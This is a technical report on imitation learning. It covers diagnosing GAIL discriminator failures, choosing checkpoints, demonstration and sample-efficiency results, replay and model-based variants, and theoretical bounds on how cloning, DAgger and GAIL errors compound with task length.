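In GAIL, a falling discriminator loss means that the learner has become easier to tell apart from the expert, so it isn't a sign of progress as a falling loss usually is in supervised learning. If the discriminator's accuracy is close to 100% within the first few rounds and the learner's behaviour doesn't improve, the discriminator has probably become too strong too early. The first thing to try is regularising the discriminator more strongly or lowering its learning rate.

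A discriminator that can only guess has an accuracy of 50% and an average loss of log 2, or 0.69. These figures can mean either that the learner has matched the expert or that the discriminator has learned very little. Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL on their table game, in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball into the other's goal. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy was 55–60%, yet the policy played badly and drifted passively towards the centre.

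To investigate, they took real positions from the expert's games, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored each version. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but p moved only between 0.50 and 0.52 over the whole range of distances, which gave the policy little to learn from. This test takes little compute and works for any feature whose importance is known in advance.

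Sohm and colleagues also mention that the discriminator might have classified pairs by speed alone. Their expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and commanded exactly 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. But if the discriminator received these commands directly, a speed threshold would have separated the expert's pairs from the policy's almost perfectly, and its accuracy would have been far above 60%. An undertrained discriminator seems a likelier explanation. In either case, the learner and the expert should have had the same speed limit.

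A discriminator that relies on an irrelevant cue usually stays highly accurate even when a person watching the rollouts sees nothing wrong. Training a second discriminator without the suspected input tests this directly. If the second is much less accurate, the first depended on that input.

Training can also go wrong when the demonstrations contain several styles. Wan and colleagues describe a maze in which 40% of the expert's runs go left and 60% go right. A crude discriminator may reward going straight ahead, which is an average of the two and leads nowhere. A learner might also settle on the right-hand route alone. AIRL's reward penalises this only lightly, because the corresponding divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, whereas taking any route the expert never takes makes it infinite. Average return may not reveal the loss of a style, so it helps to count how often the learner takes each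 route. Losing one route does no harm if the task only requires reaching the exit.

Training can also cycle. The learner drops a bad behaviour, the discriminator loses the ability to detect it, and the behaviour comes back. In the logs, the return and the discriminator's accuracy rise and fall without settling. *Right in the Right Way* lists such cycling and forgetting among the common failures of adversarial training. The standard remedy is to keep old rollouts in the discriminator's training data.

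Finally, the same settings can succeed with one seed and fail with another. On the cube task, a GAIL variant called WAIL averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.38. One run at 0.80 and three at 0.05 would give almost the same figures, so the average may not be close to any single run's score. Wan and colleagues used four seeds, while Chirra and colleagues used 16. With fewer than about five seeds, an apparent improvement from a new setting may be luck.

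### Choosing a policy without the true reward

A GAIL run produces many saved policies, or *checkpoints*, and the last is not always the best. The discriminator's scores can't rank them, because the discriminator changes between checkpoints, so a score of 0.6 early in training isn't comparable to 0.6 later. How well a policy predicts the expert's actions is also a poor guide. When Sohm and colleagues gave cloned policies up to 60 times more data, the policies went from predicting 44% of the variation in the expert's actions to predicting 67%, but their results in actual play did not improve.

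A better option is to compare whole runs with demonstrations that the discriminator never saw. Chirra and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the learner's data points would have to move to match the expert's. If the expert's positions are 0, 1 and 2 and the learner's are 0, 1 and 5, moving the 5 to 2 is enough. That is a move of 3 averaged over three points, so the distance is 1. The reward formula they selected with this measure on one game also gave high true returns on other tasks, which suggests that the measure is useful. The distance depends on the units of each feature, so the features need sensible scaling. For the kart's camera images, distances between raw pixels might reflect the scenery more than the driving.

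Some results, such as falls per lap or blocks picked up, are easy to count even when nobody can write down the full reward. These counts should include runs from unfamiliar starting points. On the cube task, GAIL's success rate fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5 when Wan and colleagues made the starting positions and goals slightly more variable than in the demonstrations. Choosing a checkpoint based only on runs from familiar starting points could hide this weakness.

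During testing, the policy should normally take its most probable action instead of sampling one. Orsini and colleagues found that this improved results. The best of 50 noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs a second test on new rollouts before anyone relies on its score.

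## How few demonstrations GAIL needs, and how much practice

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three are small textbook problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed pendulum and getting an underpowered car out of a valley. The fourth, Reacher, is the simple arm task mentioned earlier. In the other five, a simulated body has to move forward. The hardest of these is Humanoid, where the policy takes 376 numbers as input and outputs 17 control values at every step.

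Ho and Ermon used tasks with known rewards. For each task, they trained an expert on the reward with TRPO and recorded its runs. They then withheld the reward from the learners and used it only to score them. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship-learning methods. The latter two practised for as many steps as GAIL but used cost functions built from hand-picked features. The comparison did not include DAgger because the setting rules out expert queries, so the experiments can't show how much such queries would have reduced the practice needed.

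### Scores from a handful of recordings

The table gives average returns for the smallest dataset tested on each task, next to the return from random actions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL's environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 25 million |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 25 million |
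| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | −67 | 10 million |

GAIL matched the expert on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Its scores there were slightly higher than the expert's, but the differences were within the expert's own variation from run to run.

These scores come from the June 2016 preprint, in which each locomotion score averages 50 runs of a single trained policy. For the published version, Ho and Ermon repeated the training five to seven times on every task except Humanoid, so the published averages may differ somewhat, but they report the same pattern. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the locomotion tasks, and it matched the expert with the larger datasets.

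Cloning could catch up on some tasks, but it needed more demonstrations. On Hopper, its score rose from 51 with four demonstrations to 3,384 with 25. On Humanoid, it reached only 5,661 even with 240. On Walker, its score fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,599 with 25. The extra data is unlikely to have done that much harm, so the drop probably reflects variation between trained policies.

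The apprenticeship-learning results help separate the effect of the discriminator from the effect of practice. On Hopper, matching hand-picked features scored 3,572 with four demonstrations, the same as the expert. Most of the gap between cloning and GAIL on that task therefore seems to come from practice itself. This fits the earlier finding that a learner with a constant discriminator gets a third of the way to the expert's performance. HalfCheetah and Ant provide stronger evidence that the discriminator matters. Feature matching scored only 734 on HalfCheetah and −2,053 on Ant, where it did far worse than random actions.

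Reacher is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, while cloning came close to the expert. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score from −67 to −32, still well behind cloning. With 11 demonstrations the two methods were level, and with 18, cloning was ahead again. Ho and Ermon do not explain the result, and a published review of their paper criticizes the omission. A plausible reason is that reaching is a short movement with no fall to recover from, so mistakes have little chance to compound.

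### What four demonstrations cost the expert

Four Hopper demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, taken from about 4,000 steps of expert behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied the set-up, explain that it keeps only every twentieth step of each run, so the 50 pairs in each demonstration come from a run of about 1,000 steps.

They thinned the runs to make the task harder. Kostrikov and colleagues say that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full runs. Thinning hurts cloning more because cloning learns only from the pairs it receives, whereas GAIL's learner can find out by practice what happens between them. But someone who had paid for an expert's time would have no reason to discard 95% of the recording. The table therefore shows that GAIL can work from very few recorded pairs. It is weaker evidence that GAIL saves an expert much time, since the same four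 full runs might have been enough for cloning.

### How much practice GAIL used

On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, GAIL trained for 500 rounds of 50,000 environment steps, or 25 million steps per task. Humanoid took 1,500 rounds, or 75 million steps, and the three textbook problems took 1.5 million steps each. Ho and Ermon set these totals, and some policies may have matched the expert sooner.

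For Hopper, this is 125,000 steps of practice for each recorded pair. At the kart's five steps a second, 25 million steps would take 58 days of non-stop driving, or about 25,000 laps. A simulator can run much faster and restart easily after every fall, but a physical machine can't.

Ho and Ermon concede that GAIL is "not particularly sample efficient in terms of environment interaction during training". In their experiments, it needed about as many steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward, so the demonstrations replaced the reward function but did not shorten the practice. One reviewer called this inefficiency the method's major limitation and asked for more emphasis on it. Ho and Ermon add that GAIL has to find the right actions by exploring at random, while DAgger "can simply ask the expert for such actions". They expected that the most sample-efficient method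 would eventually combine a model of the environment with queries to the expert.

### Using each step more than once

Much of the 25 million comes from TRPO's need for fresh rollouts. The 2016 version of GAIL updates each network once per round, so only 500 times over 500 rounds.

Replacing TRPO with PPO reduced the total from 25 million steps to about 10 million in one comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues. Their own method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, saves more steps by reusing old ones from a replay buffer. An old step remains useful after the policy changes because it records a fact about the environment, which state followed a given action. After each run, the program updates the discriminator and the policy about once for every step just taken, using random samples from the buffer.

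Discriminator-Actor-Critic (2018) used replay to reduce the number of environment steps needed by an average factor of ten. With four demonstrations and ten seeds per task, it did better than GAIL on every task tested when both had a million steps. Replay is now a common starting point for newer methods.

### Removing the practice, or the contest

*ValueDICE*, a 2020 method by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, goes further and can train without any rollouts. It relies on the cancellation that makes reward shaping harmless. Take any function ν of state and action, and add up

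ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)

over a run of the learner's policy, discounting later steps. Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Each term cancels part of the one before, and only the value of ν at the first step remains. ValueDICE writes the comparison between learner and expert in terms of such differences. The learner's side then depends only on where runs start and how the policy acts there, and the expert's side needs only the recordings.

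In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify ValueDICE as a purely offline method. When used offline, ValueDICE has the same gap in its data as behavioral cloning.

*IQ-Learn*, from 2021, keeps the option of practice but removes the contest between two networks. It learns a single function Q(s, a), the long-run value of an action including a bonus for randomness. Q determines both the policy and the reward:

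V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected V of the next state.

Suppose two actions have Q values of 2 and 0. Then V is 2.13, and the policy picks the better action 88% of the time. If that action leads to a state with V = 1, and γ is 0.9, its implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Training adjusts Q to raise the implied reward on the expert's pairs and to lower the value of the states where runs start. A later variant, *LS-IQ*, penalises the square of the implied reward over a mixture of expert and learner data, to keep rewards from growing without limit.

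IQ-Learn derives both the policy and the reward from the same Q-function, so neither can lag behind the other. This reduces the number of practice steps, but IQ-Learn still needs practice for the same reason GAIL does, because it is the only source of information about states outside the recordings.

### Getting more from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon expected a cloned starting policy to make GAIL much faster, and later tests found little gain. Xu and colleagues explain why with a bound on the learner's imitation gap. One of its terms is

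[(expert's lead over the cloned policy under the true reward) − (the same lead under the starting reward)] / K,

where K is the number of training rounds. Suppose the expert is really 20 units better than the cloned policy, but a randomly initialised reward rates it 30 units worse. The numerator is then 50, and the term is still 5 after ten rounds. Cloning the policy reduces a different term, for the distance between the starting policy and the expert's, and leaves this one alone. Early training therefore pushes a good policy towards a meaningless reward.

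As one remedy, Jena, Liu and Sycara added the cloning loss to GAIL's objective in 2021, so that the policy is still trained to match the expert's recorded actions while the discriminator improves.

Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, instead improves the initial reward by setting it to log π_BC(a | s), the logarithm of the cloned policy's probability for the action. If the cloned policy steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the two rewards are −0.11 and −2.30. If the expert behaves as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes, the logarithm of the expert's action probability equals the true reward plus shaping terms, which don't affect how policies compare. The cloned policy approximates the expert's probabilities, so one round of supervised learning supplies both a policy and a reward. The approximation is good only near the recorded states, so the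 learner has to correct errors elsewhere through practice.

On eight simulated control tasks, with three seeds each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best of the baselines, which included IQ-Learn. On four of the tasks, it came close to expert performance with significantly fewer environment steps than the other methods. Pretraining only the policy, by cloning, was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. This supports the diagnosis, though one baseline, OLLIE, normally pretrains its reward with additional non-expert data, which it did not have here.

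### Practising in a learned model

Training the policy inside a learned model of the environment saves even more real steps. The model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each real step helps improve the model, and the policy can train on as many simulated steps as computing time allows.

The best measured figures here come from MB-AIL, a method by Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Each round has five parts:

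1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the steps.
2. Train the reward network to score the expert's pairs above the learner's.
3. Train seven models of the environment on the stored steps and the demonstrations.
4. Let the policy act in each of the seven models, and keep the imagined run with the highest total reward.
5. Train the policy on the imagined runs kept so far.

Li and colleagues compared it with cloning, GAIL and OPT-AIL, an adversarial method from 2024 that has no such model. All methods had 64 expert trajectories, and the scores are averages over three seeds. The last two columns show roughly how many real steps each method needed to reach its best performance.

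| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The model reduced the number of real steps by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5. This factor understates the difference on Humanoid, because OPT-AIL got only a third of the way to the expert's score in its 220,000 steps.

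The 60,000 steps on Hopper are about 1/400 of the 25 million used in 2016. At the kart's speed, that is 3 hours and 20 minutes of driving instead of 58 days, which would be feasible on some real machines. But the two experiments differ in more than the method. MB-AIL had 64 demonstrations, while GAIL had four. If these were complete runs of 1,000 steps, the expert took 64,000 steps, slightly more than the learner did, so the extra demonstrations may explain part of the reduction in practice steps. The Humanoid tasks also differ, since Li and colleagues' version gives the policy 45 numbers per step, while Ho and Ermon's gave 376.

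Li and colleagues also argue that a reward is usually simpler to learn than a policy, which would help explain why adversarial methods need few demonstrations. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the Walker2d score, but shrinking the policy network's layers from 1,024 units to 256 lowered it from 4,170 to 705. The second result is weaker support for the argument, because Ho and Ermon's policies walked well with only 100 units per layer. The drop at 256 units probably has more to do with Li and colleagues' training procedure than with how complicated walking is.

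### When the model is wrong

A policy that trains in a model can learn to exploit the model's errors. For example, if a model of the floating track wrongly predicts that the kart can cross a gap in the road, the policy will learn to take that shortcut, and the real kart will fall.

MB-AIL handles this through optimism. It keeps the most favourable of seven predictions, which draws the policy towards places where a large reward seems possible. The next real run then goes there, and the new data correct the model if it was wrong, though some of these errors lead to a real fall first.

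Other methods are pessimistic. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, CMIL, that subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever several models disagree. This protects the policy from bad predictions but also keeps it away from situations where the models need more data. If a gust of wind later pushes the machine into one of these situations, the policy has no reliable training in how to get back.

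Chen and colleagues' method, RECON, therefore trains two policies. The main policy avoids uncertain states, and an *explorer* looks for states that are both uncertain and recoverable. To judge whether a state is recoverable, the program lets the main policy act from there inside the model for a few steps and checks whether the discriminator's score returns to its usual level. The two rewards are

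main policy: D − 10U

explorer: D + 10UG,

where D is the discriminator's score for looking like the expert, U measures the disagreement between models, and G is the recoverability, from 0 to 1. With D = 0.6 and U = 0.03, the main policy receives 0.3. The explorer receives 0.87 if G is 0.9 and 0.63 if G is 0.1, so it prefers uncertain states near the expert's path to those from which the learner could not return.

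In a real run of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150, in short bursts spread over the run, and the main policy acts for the rest. Only the main policy is kept after training. Chen and colleagues report that RECON consistently needs fewer real steps on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. RECON's explorer targets states just off the expert's path, much like those an expert labels in DAgger. But RECON has to use its own model to find the way back to the path, and that model may be wrong about exactly those states.

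### What the benchmarks leave out

In most of these experiments, the expert is a program trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward that later scores the learner. In Ho and Ermon's tests, the expert also received the same observations as the learner, so it never reacted to anything the learner couldn't observe. A person driving the kart, however, can use what they remember from the last lap and details missing from the learner's 25-by-19-pixel image.

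The standard locomotion simulators are also deterministic, which makes a model easier to learn and lets a few recordings represent the expert's behaviour well. Li and colleagues tested the effect of randomness on a 9-by-9 grid, with a single recorded run. Each move went in the intended direction with a probability between 0.45 and 0.75, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Cloning and a learner that practised both did worse as moves became less predictable, but the learner that practised did better than cloning at every level of randomness tested.

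The advantage of practice over cloning depended on how the learner generalised from the recording. When each square had its own reward, practice did only about as well as cloning, because the learner found a reward only in squares the expert had visited. With practice, the learner came close to the best possible return when larger blocks of squares shared one reward. Such blocks suit this grid particularly well because all its true reward lies in one corner.

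Human demonstrations are harder to learn from than a program's. Kostrikov and colleagues used a virtual-reality headset to record 600 demonstrations by people steering a simulated arm, which they describe as noisy, varied and possibly suboptimal. Their method still learned from these recordings, but they were complete demonstrations of tasks as simple as touching a block, whereas Hopper needed only four demonstrations with some of the steps removed. They did not test how many of the 600 were necessary, so the figure of four is still a result about learning from a program's demonstrations.

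## How mistakes grow with the length of the task

The bounds given earlier for cloning, T²ε, and for DAgger, μTε, come from separate arguments, and this report has not yet given a comparable bound for GAIL. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) derived a bound for each of the three methods from the same starting point, the imitation gap. Each bound uses a different measure of error, so GAIL's may not be the best of the three, although it appears to be.

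### Three ways to write the imitation gap

The gap is J(π) − J(π*), the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. Swamy and colleagues work with rewards, but the formulas below use costs between 0 and 1, as before. The most direct way to write the gap adds up the cost c(s, a) of every step:

J(π) − J(π*) = E_π[Σ c(s, a)] − E_π*[Σ c(s, a)].

GAIL compares an average over the learner's runs, E_π, with an average over the expert's runs, E_π*. Estimating E_π requires rollouts of the learner's policy, while recordings of the expert are enough to estimate E_π*.

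The other two versions use *action values*. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total cost from state s to the end of the run if the next action is a and policy π chooses all the later ones. The handover argument behind DAgger's bound also works in reverse, with the expert driving first and the learner taking over. Each move of the handover then changes one action in a state that the expert reached, and the changes add up to the gap:

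J(π) − J(π*) = E_π*[Σ (Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, π*))],

where Q^π(s, π*) is the value of letting the expert choose the next action. Every state here comes from the recordings, so this version needs neither rollouts nor queries. It describes cloning. The recordings don't show how the learner would carry on after a wrong action, however, and Q^π depends on that.

In the original order, with the learner driving first, the argument gives

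J(π) − J(π*) = E_π[Σ (Q^π*(s, π) − Q^π*(s, π*))].

The states now come from the learner's rollouts, and the formula needs the expert's action in each of them, which is what DAgger collects.

All three formulas are exact and give the same number, but nobody knows c or Q. Swamy and colleagues replace the unknown function with whichever function in a chosen class makes the learner look worst, and train the policy against it, which turns each method into a game between a policy and a discriminator. Ordinary cloning and DAgger, which use a fixed loss, are the special case in which the class contains one function. GAIL doesn't quite fit the framework, because its discriminator's training objective uses logarithms instead of a plain difference in expected cost.

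### Where the powers of T come from

Let ε be the average mismatch per step that remains after training. In GAIL's formula, the unknown function is the cost of one step, which is at most 1, so the total over T steps is at most Tε. In cloning's formula, it is the cost of the rest of the learner's run, which can be as large as T, so the total can reach T²ε. DAgger's formula gives the earlier bound of μTε because it measures the cost of each wrong action as if the expert took over afterwards.

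| Method | What the learner matches | States compared | Needs besides recordings | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Costs of single steps | Learner's and expert's | Rollouts | O(εT) |
| Cloning | Learner's action values | Expert's | Nothing | O(εT²) |
| DAgger | Expert's action values | Learner's | Rollouts and queries | O(εμT) |

The O notation omits constant factors. Each bound covers every algorithm of its type, so ValueDICE, trained offline, has the same T² bound as cloning. Swamy and colleagues also constructed tasks where the gap grows as εT for GAIL and as εT² for cloning.

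GAIL requires no expert queries, and its bound has no μ. But its ε includes every difference between the learner's runs and the expert's, such as all the time spent in bad states after a mistake. In their simplest form, the other two ε values count only wrong actions.

### Loop and Cliff

Two small tasks illustrate the difference. In *Loop*, the learner tries to stay in one good state. A wrong action leads to a second state that the expert never visits, and one correct action leads back. Each step that ends outside the good state adds 1 to the loss. In *Cliff*, a wrong action sends the learner over an edge, and that step and every later one add 1 to the loss, regardless of any later action.

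In the earlier worst case for cloning, with T = 100, the learner has a 0.1 chance of error at the first step but none in any later state that the expert visits. In Loop, the learner has no example of the way back, so after a first error it also chooses wrongly at every step in the second state. It loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, so the gap is 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as in the other task.

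| Measure | Loop | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per step in the expert's states (cloning's ε) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wrong actions per step in the learner's states (DAgger's ε) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Extra cost per step in the learner's runs (GAIL's ε) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recovery cost μ | 1 | 100 |
| Actual gap | 10 | 10 |

Each bound equals exactly 10 when calculated with its own ε. For DAgger, the calculation is 1 × 100 × 0.1 in Loop and 100 × 100 × 0.001 in Cliff.

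Suppose each method reduces its own ε to 0.001. In Loop, the bound is 10 for cloning and 0.1 for both DAgger and GAIL. DAgger's expert labels the second state, so the learner can find out how to leave it. In Cliff, GAIL's bound is still 0.1, but DAgger's is 10, the same as cloning's. The expert can label the states after a fall, but the learner can't recover from it. The action that caused the fall counts as one error in 100 steps, even though it spoils all 100.

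GAIL's figure in Cliff is lower because the same ε sets a stricter requirement for GAIL than for cloning or DAgger. If errors occur only at the first step, an ε of 0.001 allows GAIL's learner to fall in one run in 1,000, but allows a learner trained by cloning or DAgger to fall in one run in ten. GAIL's learner therefore has to make errors a hundred times less often at that step.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for a task in which the learner can fall at each step with probability ε. As in the earlier example with evenly spread errors, the gap grows with T² while εT is small. The gap stays proportional to T only if the error rate shrinks as 1/T, so a task twice as long requires half the error rate. Practice and expert queries can both help reduce the error rate, but neither removes this requirement.

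### What the recovery cost measures

Many tasks lie between Loop and Cliff. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which the expert needs k steps to recover from a mistake. DAgger's bound is then kTε, while cloning's remains T²ε. With k = 10 and the same T and ε as before, the bounds are 1 and 10. We can therefore read the recovery cost as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to undo the worst mistake. Ross and colleagues describe it as small if the expert soon returns to about the same states it would have been in without the mistake.

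μ also depends on which costs matter. Swamy and colleagues define it for an expert and a class of functions, taking the worst function in the class. Suppose a car scrapes a wall and returns to its lane within two seconds. The expert has recovered if the cost is distance from the centre of the lane, but if every step with damaged paintwork costs 1, the expert never recovers and μ is close to T. An engineer estimating μ for a real task must first decide which kinds of damage count.

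Good coverage in the recordings can also limit how much mistakes compound. Spencer and colleagues consider an expert who visits every state at least 1/C times as often as the learner does, perhaps because the recordings include some wobbles and corrections. The bound for cloning is then the smaller of CμTε and T²ε. With C = 5 and μ = 2, the bound falls from 10 to 1. Their method, ALICE, can remove the factor C by using a simulator to estimate which states the learner visits and giving more weight to recorded examples from those states. ALICE needs no new labels, but it can't help in states the expert never visited, where C is infinite.

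### GAIL's harder search

A small ε is also harder for GAIL to find. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree-shaped task in which every action leads to a different branch and the expert always takes the rightmost one. With two actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible runs, and GAIL's learner has to choose among whole runs because each action determines which states come next. Cloning and DAgger work with a fixed set of states at each stage of training, so for them the same task is 100 separate choices between two actions.

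These figures are the number of options, not the number of attempts a learner would need. In this tree, a discriminator that rewards each correct turn would guide the learner along the expert's path fairly quickly. In the worst case, only the end of the right path earns a reward, and the search time grows exponentially with the length of the path.

One remedy is to start practice runs from states in the recordings, so that the learner can practise the end of a task before mastering the beginning. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), this exponentially reduces the number of environment steps needed in such worst cases. This remedy requires a simulator, or a machine that someone can place in any recorded state.

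### AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL

Swamy and colleagues built one new algorithm for each type of game.

*AdVIL* learns only from recorded demonstrations. In each recorded state, the discriminator scores the expert's action and the learner's. The discriminator is trained to widen the difference between the two scores, and the policy is trained to narrow it. Behavioral cloning treats all wrong actions alike, while AdVIL can put more weight on those with a larger estimated effect. The discriminator's learning rate is 100 times the policy's.

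*AdRIL* collects rollouts in the environment, as GAIL does, but replaces the discriminator network with a simple rule. State-action pairs from the expert's recordings get a reward of 1, and pairs from earlier rollouts get a negative reward proportional to 1/k, where k is the round number. An off-policy algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

*DAeQuIL* collects rollouts and expert labels as DAgger does. In each round, it also trains a discriminator to tell the learner's actions from the expert's in the same states, and keeps that discriminator as a loss. It then trains the next policy to minimise the losses from all rounds so far.

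AdVIL and AdRIL were tested on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, with five training runs per method. AdVIL performed about as well as behavioral cloning and ValueDICE on most tests. It needed 50,000 training updates on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, while ValueDICE needed 500,000 on each. Longer training could make AdVIL's policy collapse, but sudden swings in the policy's loss were a warning sign that could be detected without rollouts.

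AdRIL did better than GAIL on both robots with 500,000 environment steps, using five recorded runs for HalfCheetah and 20 for Ant. GAIL had far more steps, 25 million, in Ho and Ermon's tests, and AdRIL's replay of old steps probably accounts for part of its lead. Swamy and colleagues also tried six settings for how often AdRIL updates its reward, kept the most stable, and changed how AdRIL samples data on Ant.

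DAgger and DAeQuIL differed most clearly in a simulated drone flight through a forest, where the expert passed some trees on the left and others on the right. DAgger, trained with squared error, learned to average the two and flew into the first tree. DAeQuIL got much further over ten trials on the same forest layout. However, the experimenters had given it two hand-picked signals, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading, which together reward a swerve in either direction. DAgger failed because of the squared-error loss rather than how it collected data, so a policy that can represent two separate options might also have fixed the problem. In a simulated moon landing where the position of the lander's legs was hidden from the policy, both methods quickly matched the expert.

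None of these tests shows T² growth. With 25 recorded runs, plain cloning scored 2,083 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 on Ant, about 97% and 98% of the expert's scores. Spencer and colleagues had already found similar results on the usual benchmarks. Their cloned policies, also trained on 25 runs, scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d against 5,496. Their Ant policies were further behind, at 3,353 against 4,186, though scores varied widely.

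Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy for compounding error to appear, because the learner can represent the expert's policy almost exactly. They attribute the weak cloning results in earlier papers, including Ho and Ermon's, to limited training and small models. Spencer and colleagues used networks with two layers of 512 units, compared with 100 units per layer in Ho and Ermon's. The thinned recordings in Ho and Ermon's tests probably also weakened their cloning results.

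### Whether cloning has to lose T²

Swamy's (2021) plain-language account of the framework, *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes a simulator or a queryable expert as both necessary and sufficient for learning good policies. Cliff shows that a queryable expert may not be sufficient. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that either is necessary.

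The argument measures disagreement per run instead of per step. Let p be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. As in the proof of the T² bound, the gap is at most pT. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, p is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Cloning can therefore estimate p from the recordings without correcting for the different states the learner visits.

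The T² appears only when p is inferred from the error per step, which allows p to be as high as Tε. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can control p directly by minimising the *log loss*, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the expert's recorded actions. For a given number of demonstrations, their limit on p doesn't depend on T, so the gap grows only in proportion to T. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can improve on this for every class of policies, even when μ is 1.

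This is consistent with the bounds in the table, which start from a given ε rather than a given number of demonstrations. But it means that learning from recordings doesn't have to lead to T² growth. The result for cloning has three main conditions: the expert's actions are not random, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and its class of policies includes the expert's. If the learner trains a separate policy for each step, the T² growth returns, and queries can help when μ is small.

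Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the length of several tasks. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1, so a gap that grew in proportion to T would look flat. On Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the scaled gap did not grow significantly with T. It did grow on a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also need a more complex policy. In each test, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

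Queries can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, of a two-step task where the expert's first action is random and very hard to predict, but the second is easy to learn and corrects any mistake. Cloning has to learn the complicated first step, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the errors of simple policies can compound even when the expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic. If the environment is unstable, this holds for policies of any kind. As in Spencer and colleagues' analysis, sufficient coverage in the expert's data avoids the problem.

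### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Sometimes none of the policies available to the learner matches the expert's, however much data there is. A camera may miss a hand gesture that a human driver would see, or a robot's joints may not allow a person's movements. If the best available policy still errs at a rate of ε in the expert's states, Foster and colleagues' analysis of ordinary cloning again allows a performance gap of T²ε.

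Querying the expert and practicing in a simulator don't always solve this either. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, the number of queries or simulator steps needed can grow exponentially with the task length T. This holds even if the expert reports the long-run value of each action, which is more than DAgger requires.

Starting practice from the expert's states can also fail. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested a similar case with a four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the expert's route. Of the methods that practised, only theirs, GUITAR, solved the maze. GUITAR started practice runs from states along a route the robot could follow. In the main experiments, those states came from the best policy available to the robot, which an engineer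 would not normally have in advance.

It remains open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner is less capable than the expert. A skilled driver may correct a skid easily, which makes μ small, while a robot with slower steering can't make the same correction. Chen and colleagues base their recoverability score on the learner's own policy instead, but use it to guide exploration, not to bound the gap between learner and expert.

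## How many demonstrations, labels and trial runs the proofs require

The horizon bounds take the learner's error rate as given and do not cover how much data it takes to reach that rate. Compared with cloning, querying the expert does not in general reduce the number of whole demonstrations needed, but it can greatly reduce the number of individual labels.

### Counting whole demonstrations

Foster and colleagues limit the imitation gap of a cloned policy using three numbers. N is the number of demonstrations. R is the largest total reward that any run can collect. B is the number of policies the learner can choose from, which together form its *policy class*. If the expert never acts at random, the class contains the expert's policy and training uses log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

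gap ≤ 8R log(2B/δ) / N.

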